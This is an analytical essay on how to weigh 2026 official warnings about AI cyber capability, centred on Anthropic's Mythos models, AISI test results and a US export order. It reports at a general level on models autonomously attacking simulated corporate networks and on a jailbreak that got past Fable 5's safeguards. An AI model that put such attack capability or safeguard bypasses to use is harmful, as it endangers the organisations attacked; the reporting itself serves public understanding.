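The officials probably relied on Anthropic's account. The company had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials beforehand, which would explain how the meeting took place the same day as the announcement. Bloomberg mentioned no test by the Treasury or the Federal Reserve. Hassett told Fox News that Anthropic would hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out", which suggests they had not yet done so. The meeting looks like a precautionary warning, and a reasonable one given how much damage an attack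 on a large bank could do.

Bessent had also worried about AI before Mythos. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* traces his concern partly to threats to the systems banks use to move money, and reports that models such as Mythos added to the pressure in the spring. An official who is already worried needs less new evidence to call a meeting, so the meeting reveals less about the new model.

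However, the administration had little reason to advertise Anthropic's product, since the two were fighting in court over the Pentagon's labelling of the company as a supply-chain risk. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the financial system and was unrelated to the dispute.

### AISI's own test

AISI needed Anthropic's permission to use the model, but it chose and ran its own tests. It reported them in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

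Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI ran each model five times on the two hardest of the four difficulty levels, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so this budget limits how long it can keep working. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

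Each of these challenges tests a single skill. An attacker in a real company's network has to combine many skills over hours or days, so AISI also used a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview had up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. It completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

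Because the model had only ten attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is wide, running from about 7% to 65%. Its lead over other models is more certain. AISI also gave Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ten attempts each with the same budget, and neither finished. If all three models were equally able, there would be about a 3% chance that all three successes came from Mythos Preview.

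The range was also easier than a well-run company network. It had no defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on computers that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure shows little about whether it could attack the industrial ones. A later version of the model completed this range too. In one respect AISI may have understated what the model could do, because its performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

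AISI's results supported Anthropic's general claim that the model was unusually good at hacking. They did not confirm that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in real software, because AISI had not tested that.

### The open letter and its growth rate

On 15 April the UK's Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, and Security Minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote an open letter to business leaders. The letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), referred to Anthropic's announcement of the week before and AISI's test of the model, and noted that OpenAI had expanded its own restricted-access programme for cybersecurity the previous night. Company news seems to have triggered the letter, but the ministers had a government test to support their warning, which Bessent and Powell apparently did not.

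The ministers also wrote that AISI assessed frontier model capabilities to be doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview compares models but gives no doubling time.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published after the Mythos evaluation, explains an internal estimate from February 2026, before AISI reported on Mythos Preview. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. To see how much the new figure depended on any single model, AISI left out each one in turn, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

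Rounding 4.7 would normally give five, so either someone rounded the figure down to four, or AISI had given the ministers a newer estimate that it did not publish. A newer estimate is possible because Mythos Preview did much better than the February trend predicted. AISI said it was unclear whether the model belonged to a new, faster trend. The four-month figure was already in the original letter, Kendall and Jarvis's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), so it was not a correction made when the government updated the web page on 22 April.

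The difference in doubling time compounds over a year. A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year (2^(12/4)). At 4.7 months it grows about 5.9-fold, and at eight months about 2.8-fold. The ministers were right that AISI had measured a large speed-up, but they overstated the published rate.

Kendall and Jarvis also widened the claim by writing of "frontier model capabilities", which a business leader could easily take to include everything a model does. AISI had measured the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% success, using a particular set of tasks and a small token budget.

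### How the alarm spread among regulators

Financial authorities reacted quickly. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April to discuss Mythos, according to Bloomberg. By 13 April the Bank of England had put the model on the agenda of a joint group with financial firms, as Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reports.

On 14 April Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, told an audience in New York that Anthropic might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). He thought he had woken up to it "last Friday", which was 10 April. Anthropic had made its announcement three days earlier, but Hassett discussed the bank meeting on television that Friday. The American officials' reaction, rather than the announcement,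 may have caught Bailey's attention, or he may have misremembered the date.

Later that week, finance ministers and central bankers gathered in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Most policymakers had expected to talk mainly about the conflict in the Middle East, but concern over Mythos dominated their discussions, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Bailey, who also chairs the Financial Stability Board, said global regulators would have to evaluate the threat rapidly, but he did not claim to have done so himself.

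The clearest example of officials building on one another's warnings came from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. On 21 April its director for infrastructure, Natalie Black, wrote to operators of essential services. Her letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), cited Anthropic's announcement, AISI's evaluation, the ministers' open letter and a note from the NCSC. These four sources overlapped, because the ministers had relied on Anthropic and AISI, and AISI had helped write the NCSC note, as AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* shows.

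Kendall and Jarvis wrote that AISI found Mythos Preview "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. Black later wrote that AISI had found it "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. AISI used neither phrase in its evaluation, which called the model "a step up" and reported continued improvement on the capture-the-flag tasks and significant improvement on the simulated attacks. Because the two official accounts of the same test differ so much, a reader should check the scores.

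On 22 April, the Bank of England's joint group with financial firms declared the sector "prepared" for such developments, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). teiss' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* reports that British banks still had no access to Mythos in May, and that Bailey blamed a delay that seemed to involve the US administration.

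The UK's financial authorities issued their formal warning on 15 May. The Bank of England's *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* (2026) states that current models could already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve in cybersecurity, at greater speed and lower cost. It cites no test for this claim, which goes further than AISI's April evaluation. That evaluation left open how Claude Mythos Preview would do against a well-defended network. In a footnote, the three bodies added that they were reinforcing existing messages and did not intend to set new expectations.

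Anthropic may have supplied some of their information privately. The law firm CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that the company had agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief members of the Financial Stability Board on weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system's defences, and that the joint statement followed that agreement. Any evidence from such a briefing would still have come from the company.

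| Date (2026) | Who warned or reacted | What they appear to have relied on | New public test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Anthropic's account | None |
| 10 April | Bank of Canada | News of the model | None |
| 14 April | Governor of the Bank of England | Anthropic's announcement | None |
| By 15 April | AISI | Its own tests | Capture-the-flag tasks and two cyber ranges |
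| 15 April | UK ministers | Anthropic's announcement and AISI's tests | None, but a growth estimate from AISI |
| 21 April | Ofcom | Anthropic, AISI, the ministers and the NCSC | None |
| 15 May | Bank of England, FCA and UK Treasury | No stated source for the claim about capability | None |

### Counting the same evidence twice

Someone following the news that spring could easily have thought that several authorities had independently found the model dangerous. Treating repeated evidence as new is called double counting, and it can greatly change a reader's conclusion.

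For the reader in the previous section, one cautious body's warning, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, raised the odds of a speed-up from 0.25 to 0.375, and the probability from 20% to about 27%. Now suppose that five such bodies issue warnings and the reader treats them as independent:

0.25 × 1.5^5 ≈ 1.90

Odds of 1.90 correspond to a probability of about 65.5%. If all five bodies were repeating one company's account, the reader's estimate should be 27%, and the extra 38 percentage points come from counting the same evidence five times.

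The correct calculation for two warnings, A and B, takes account of what the second body already knew:

combined ratio = [P(A if true) / P(A if false)] × [P(B given A, if true) / P(B given A, if false)]

If the second body would have repeated the first warning whether or not it was true, the second fraction is 1 and B's warning adds no evidence. Bodies rarely repeat a warning without any checking. A regulator's staff may look into a claim and advise against a warning if it seems wrong. If four later bodies each checked enough for their warnings to multiply the odds by 1.1, the odds would rise from 0.375 to about 0.55, and the probability from 27% to 35%.

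Journalists can also count the same evidence twice. The New York Times' *Bessent and Powell's A.I. Anxiety* noted that some sceptics had called Anthropic's move fearmongering or marketing, then said that reports of the bank meeting "underscored real-world concerns" about such models. The meeting showed that senior officials were concerned, but it was weak evidence against the sceptics because the officials were responding to the company whose claims were in dispute.

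AISI's test should count as separate evidence, since the model could have done badly on it, which would have contradicted Anthropic. AISI did publish the model's failure on "Cooling Tower". A repeated warning can also contain new evidence about a different claim. The Bank of England may have added nothing to what was known about Mythos Preview, but it knows far more than Anthropic about what would happen if hackers disabled a large bank.

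### The dispute over Anthropic's claims

Anthropic had a commercial interest in people believing that its model was extraordinarily powerful. According to Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026), people argued for weeks over whether the model began a new era of AI-aided hacking or the company was hyping a fairly normal improvement. The commercial interest cannot settle this, because a company can profit from a true claim. The sceptics also had a technical argument.

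In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of AISLE took flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave the relevant pieces of code to small, cheap models. AISLE runs its own AI system for finding software flaws, so it competes with Anthropic's approach. One of the flaws, a 17-year-old bug in the FreeBSD operating system, could give an attacker complete control of a machine. All eight models Fort tested found it, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Anthropic was charging $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview. Fort concluded that the system built around a model mattered more than the model. According to the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, prominent commentators including Bruce Schneier and Gary Marcus quoted his work.

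But Fort had already done much of the searching. He gave each model the faulty function and some context about where its data came from, while Mythos Preview had to find the flaws in whole software projects. Fort acknowledged this, but argued that a well-designed system would narrow the search in the same way. The small models also did much worse on the subtler OpenBSD flaw. Only one of the eight identified the full chain of errors behind it, and another classified the code as secure.

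Two days after Anthropic's announcement, a critic pointed out a more serious problem. One of the small models still reported a vulnerability in the FreeBSD code after it had been fixed. Fort then tested six models three times each on the fixed code. Only one recognised every time that the code was safe, and three wrongly reported a flaw every time. If a model reports a flaw in both the faulty and the fixed code, its user can't tell from the reports which version is safe.

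Fort also found a limit to the small models' ability to write attacks. The FreeBSD flaw gave an attacker room for only about 304 bytes, and the full attack needed more than 1,000. Mythos Preview got round this by splitting the attack across 15 requests. None of the small models came up with that method when he gave them the problem, although several suggested other approaches that looked plausible. He did not test those approaches, and he said his experiments did not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish.

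Mythos Preview clearly did better than earlier models on AISI's range, which tested attacks from start to finish. AISI later tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, and estimated that the best it had tested by June 2026, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on the cyber ranges. The small models' success on isolated pieces of code therefore did not mean that open models had caught up, but it did suggest that others would soon have similar abilities.

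Software makers could check Anthropic's claims about finding flaws against their own products. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had used Claude Opus 4.6 to scan the browser and fixed 22 security flaws. With an early version of Mythos Preview it found and fixed 271, according to Mozilla's account in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla had worked with Anthropic on both scans, but it had little reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its own browser. It also said that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen, as The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports, so the advance was in how many flaws the model found and how quickly.

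The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were less impressed. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in their code and reported four others that were not real. Curl is among the most heavily checked software, and its maintainers had already scanned it with several other AI tools, so there may have been little left to find.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). The model was therefore very probably ahead, though by an uncertain amount. Some of the disagreement arose because testers had used an earlier, weaker version of the model.

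Epoch AI was less sure about how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with equal funding. Officials who cite the number of flaws a new model has found are therefore giving weak evidence of a jump in capability, unless someone has run an older model on the same software with the same budget.

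## Separating growing capability from other concerns

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals everywhere from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) described this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The department withdrew the order on 30 June. AI capability did not rise and fall with the order over those 18 days, so the forcefulness of official action is an unreliable measure of AI progress.

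Readers can check for this mistake by asking whether officials would have issued the same warning if capability had not grown. If they probably would have acted anyway, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the warning is weak evidence of capability growth, however drastic the action.

Whether a warning reflects growing capability depends on the starting date. If AI capability had stopped growing in 2023, nobody in Washington would have cared much about a jailbreak in 2026, because there would have been little for it to unlock. A test of recent progress has to assume that capability stopped growing only a few months before the warning, after the last advance officials knew about. For the June order, that date is April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

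### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing could use it. The US government and AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

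Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of those safeguards. Herrera and Nolan's sources said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on Thursday during a call with White House officials about something else, and that the officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. But a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

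On Friday the government asked Anthropic to take the models down, but the two sides disagree about how it asked. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had begged the company for hours to cooperate, while a person close to Anthropic said the company was given a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

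The letter barred foreign nationals, not Americans, from using the two models. Under US export rules, letting a foreign national use a controlled technology counts as exporting it, even if that person is in the United States, so the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The size of the shutdown is therefore a poor guide to how alarming the government's evidence was.

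The legal procedure also required less deliberation than the order might suggest. Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It has often sent such letters to chip companies that sell to China, although Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The order took officials about a day, so it is weaker evidence that they were serious than a binding order usually is.

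### What the jailbreak exposed

Anthropic argued from the first evening that the flaw was minor. It said the technique had found a few simple, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later published a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic named could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

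Anthropic also distinguished universal jailbreaks from narrow ones, which unlock only a specific behaviour. The company said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It had deliberately set the safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it said the Amazon finding fell within this safety margin.

Some officials saw the finding very differently. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. A White House official told Politico that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". Neither Amazon's report nor the NSA's view of it is public.

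Katie Moussouris, a security expert, read the report after Anthropic gave her a copy. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, which in her view showed abilities that defenders need. More than 80 security executives and experts then signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, Freifeld of Reuters reported. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

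Test results from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, partly support the signatories. Its July report on a Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), includes scores for Anthropic's April model, Mythos Preview, but not for Mythos 5. Mythos Preview clearly led GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, an important part of hacking, scoring 57.2% against 40.7% on ExploitBench. The two were roughly level on CTF-Archive, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, where Mythos Preview scored 65.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 70.5%.

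Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could produce the specific results in the Amazon report. It can't rule out that a more determined user of the same technique would have got further. But a reader who wants to know how fast AI is progressing doesn't need to settle this, because the jailbreak revealed no new AI ability on either account. It exposed abilities that were already common if Anthropic was right, or that Anthropic had been describing since April if the officials were right.

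### The fear of diversion

Lutnick's letter gave a reason beyond the jailbreak. According to Freifeld, he saw an unacceptable risk that Chinese, Russian or other hostile military intelligence services might use the models, either directly or through diversion, the export-control term for a product reaching someone other than its approved user.

This worry predated Fable 5. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that would get access to Mythos, and the administration approved it. The company later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan describe. Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked it to, a source close to the company said. White House officials say in Axios'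 *They screwed us* (2026) that the administration first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the order, over this kind of access.

The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said the order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the order.

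These reports come mostly from unnamed people with a side to defend. If they are even roughly right, part of the government wanted this order before the new models were public, because of who was using the old one. That would largely answer the test question.

Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude, which is not evidence of what its models can do. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. A source close to the company replied that it had never refused to fix anything. The two sides were already in dispute over military use of Anthropic's models.

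One of the officials' reasons did concern capability. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Another Axios report, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), quotes an official who wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems. This reason concerns the level of capability, since officials believed that models at or above the level of Mythos were dangerous in hostile hands. They would hardly have restricted a model they thought harmless. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter of 18 June in which members of Congress asked Commerce what principled distinctions, if any, it was drawing between advanced models.

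### What CAISI tested

When Kessler was asked in July whether Jassy's warning had prompted the order, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call," but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member of Congress pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job.

Kessler's answer does not establish what CAISI had found by 12 June. CAISI had an agreement with Anthropic to test models before release, and the government did not object to Fable 5's release, according to people close to the company. If CAISI had measured a dangerous new ability before 9 June, officials would have had a reason to object then. CAISI could also have examined the Amazon report between Thursday evening and Friday afternoon, but that was little time for a capability evaluation.

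The only public account of CAISI's work on Fable 5 comes from Anthropic, which wrote on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The wording warrants some caution because Anthropic was reporting praise for its own product. If the account is accurate, the government's testers thought well even of the original safeguards, which were in place when the government acted. Either way, Anthropic described tests of the safeguards, not of whether the model had become more capable.

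### What changed before the reversal

The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for named organisations and their foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes his letter, which referred to "significant progress" and to Commerce's evaluation of diversion risks. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

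By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company said the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and Anthropic passed those requests to the less capable Opus 4.8.

Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic also promised to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

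In his announcement, Lutnick cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not publish the evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell how much the classifier and the promises each influenced the decision. The return of Mythos 5 suggests that the promises mattered. That model has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 by design, and fixing a hole in Fable 5's safeguards would have done little to make Mythos 5 safer.

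### What the order and its withdrawal say about capability

A simple model separates the part of the risk that changed from the part that did not. Let H be the harm that a hostile user could do with the model's full abilities, and let p be the probability that such a user gains access to them:

expected harm = p × H

Suppose officials put the probability of harm, p, at 1% when Fable 5 came out and at 5% after Amazon's report. Expected harm rises fivefold, although the size of the harm, H, is the same. A better classifier, a list of approved users and a promise to report misuse can each lower p without making the model less capable.

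This fits what happened in June. Neither side has suggested that the two models became weaker between the order and its withdrawal. According to Sobhan, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons on the day the controls ended, so the administration had evidently not decided that such models were harmless.

The order is therefore reasonable evidence that senior officials thought the models' abilities were dangerous in the wrong hands, but it adds little to what AISI had shown about that level of capability in April. It is weaker evidence that capability was growing faster. Suppose the chance of such an order in June was 30% if growth had sped up since April and 25% if it had not. The likelihood ratio would be 1.2, which would raise a 20% prior probability of faster growth to only 23%. The withdrawal is equally weak evidence against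 faster growth.

Capability may have risen between April and June. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Comparing its test scores with those of Mythos Preview is a better way to measure any improvement than relying on the order, which would have made sense even without one.

The government's treatment of OpenAI that month looks more like a response to capability. On 26 June OpenAI said it had delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and was limiting the model to vetted partners. This fits the official's remark to Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. But officials would apply such a rule to every model at or above that level, regardless of how quickly developers had reached it.

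### Alarm about a rival

Officials may also be alarmed because another country is catching up. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that seemed to rival the best public American models at a far lower price. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. The surprise was mainly that a Chinese company had built such a model, and so cheaply, since an American company already had one of similar ability.

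A follower can narrow its gap with the leader without any change in the leader's speed. Suppose a follower's best model is 8 months behind the leader's at the start of a year and 6 months behind at the end. In those 12 months, the follower has made progress that took the leader 14 months, so it has moved about 1.17 times as fast as the leader did over the same ground. This ratio doesn't show how fast the leader is moving now. If the gap had stayed at 8 months, the follower would have matched the leader's earlier pace.

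In September 2025, CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a comparison of three DeepSeek models, including R1, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

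Much of that evaluation covered concerns other than capability. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Downloads of the company's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January. These findings may justify a warning against using DeepSeek's products, whether or not AI models are still improving.

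CAISI ran its tests months after R1's release, against newer American models such as GPT-5, so the results do not measure how close R1 was to the American frontier when it appeared, or prove that January's alarm was baseless. They do show that DeepSeek had not overtaken the American frontier by the autumn. In November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it the most capable Chinese model so far but still behind the leading American ones.

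By May 2026 CAISI could express the gap in months. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well across nine benchmarks as GPT-5, which had come out roughly eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures suggested the model was about as good as American models only two months old. CAISI's figure is more credible because it fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results and included non-public tests, which developers cannot easily prepare for. The choice of benchmarks still matters, however. V4 Pro was within a few percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three sets of competition mathematics problems, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private software engineering test.

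To combine such different tests, CAISI used a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that model i solves task j is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The software estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time, so a lag of eight months can make a large difference in practice.

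Alarm returned in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, AISI and CAISI published a joint test of its hacking abilities, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which it trailed the most capable models. Across 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is being able to run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

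The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network on which AISI had tested Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts and averaged 17 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 in April with the same token limit, so on this test a Chinese model in July was slightly ahead of an American one from February. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack, and Moonshot planned to publish the model for anyone to download.

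This was serious news for a company that has to defend its network. In April only one model had completed the range, and access to it was restricted. By late July a model that anyone could run was about to join it. This was still evidence that the capability was spreading. The scores that the institutes gave for American models, as a comparison, were better evidence of growth at the frontier. The strongest American models now averaged 28.5 steps, up from 22 for Mythos Preview in April, and the two best completed the attack in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts, up from 3.

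### Copying, and the view from China

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued an advisory about distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of requests and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The copy can gain some of the original's abilities for much less than they cost to develop. Albergotti had noted the danger in June that China might try to copy Mythos this way if it gained access.

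A warning about distillation concerns the spread of AI capabilities and the loss of an American company's investment. The agencies would have had reason to issue it even if frontier models had not improved since the spring. Rivals would still have wanted to copy the models on sale, and they would have come closer to matching them without new improvements to catch up with.

To the extent that a Chinese model was distilled from an American one, its scores partly reflect what the American model could already do, so counting both as signs of rapid progress would again be double counting. Distillation may also work better for some skills than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at developing exploits. One plausible reason is that safeguards on public American models block many hacking requests,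 which would leave few good examples to learn from.

China's intelligence chief has also warned about American models. Anthropic prohibits the use of its products in China, and Chinese officials do not get the early access that AISI and CAISI have. Such a warning therefore probably relies on what American companies and agencies publish, or on intelligence that readers cannot check. If it relies on published material, it repeats American evidence and should not count as separate confirmation. It also largely fails the test question, because a government has reason to worry about a rival's lead whether or not that lead is growing.

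Allies can be alarmed for similar reasons. Sobhan reported that after the June order, some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. They were worried about depending on the United States, and a less capable model that European companies relied on could have caused the same worry.

The table sorts these cases by type of claim. The third column is a judgement about whether officials would have acted if the best models had stopped improving a few months earlier.

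| Case | Main kind of claim | Likely even if the frontier had stood still? | What it adds about growth at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reaction to DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Spread to a rival | Yes | Very little |
| CAISI on DeepSeek, September 2025 | Relative level, weak safeguards and political bias | Yes | Little, as it mainly compares countries |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Relative level | Yes | Some, from dated scores for American models |
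| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June 2026 | Weak safeguards and spread to hostile states, assuming a dangerous level | Probably | Very little |
| Withdrawal of the order, 30 June 2026 | Lower risk of diversion | Yes | None |
| Request to delay GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Apparently a dangerous level | Uncertain | Little without test results |
| AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3, July 2026 | Level, weak safeguards and spread | Yes | Some, from American scores on the same range as in April |
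| NSA, CISA and FBI advisory on distillation, September 2026 | Spread through copying | Yes | Very little |
| Chinese intelligence chief's warning about US models | Threat from a rival's models | Probably | Very little without independent evidence |

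## Weighing warnings whose evidence is secret or missing

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner said at a public hearing that Anthropic's Mythos had broken into almost all of "our classified systems". Eleven days later the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries wrote that frontier AI would transform hacking within months. Neither warning included a test result that the public could examine.

Warner described a real test whose details are secret. The agencies cited no evidence, and readers should not assume they were withholding any.

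### From a classified test to a viral claim

Warner is vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, but he was speaking at a Banking Committee hearing on AI and the economy. He said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command, had told him Mythos did this "not in weeks, but in hours". According to the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the four witnesses came from an industry association and three policy institutes, so none of them could confirm or correct him.

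The best account of the test appeared twelve days later, in the Associated Press article *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. An unnamed US official said that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together through Project Glasswing. According to the official, the model found some vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

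That is a weaker claim than Warner's. A flaw gives an attacker a possible way in, but the attacker still needs a working exploit, and other defences may stop the exploit. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, had found flaws in Firefox that it could rarely exploit.

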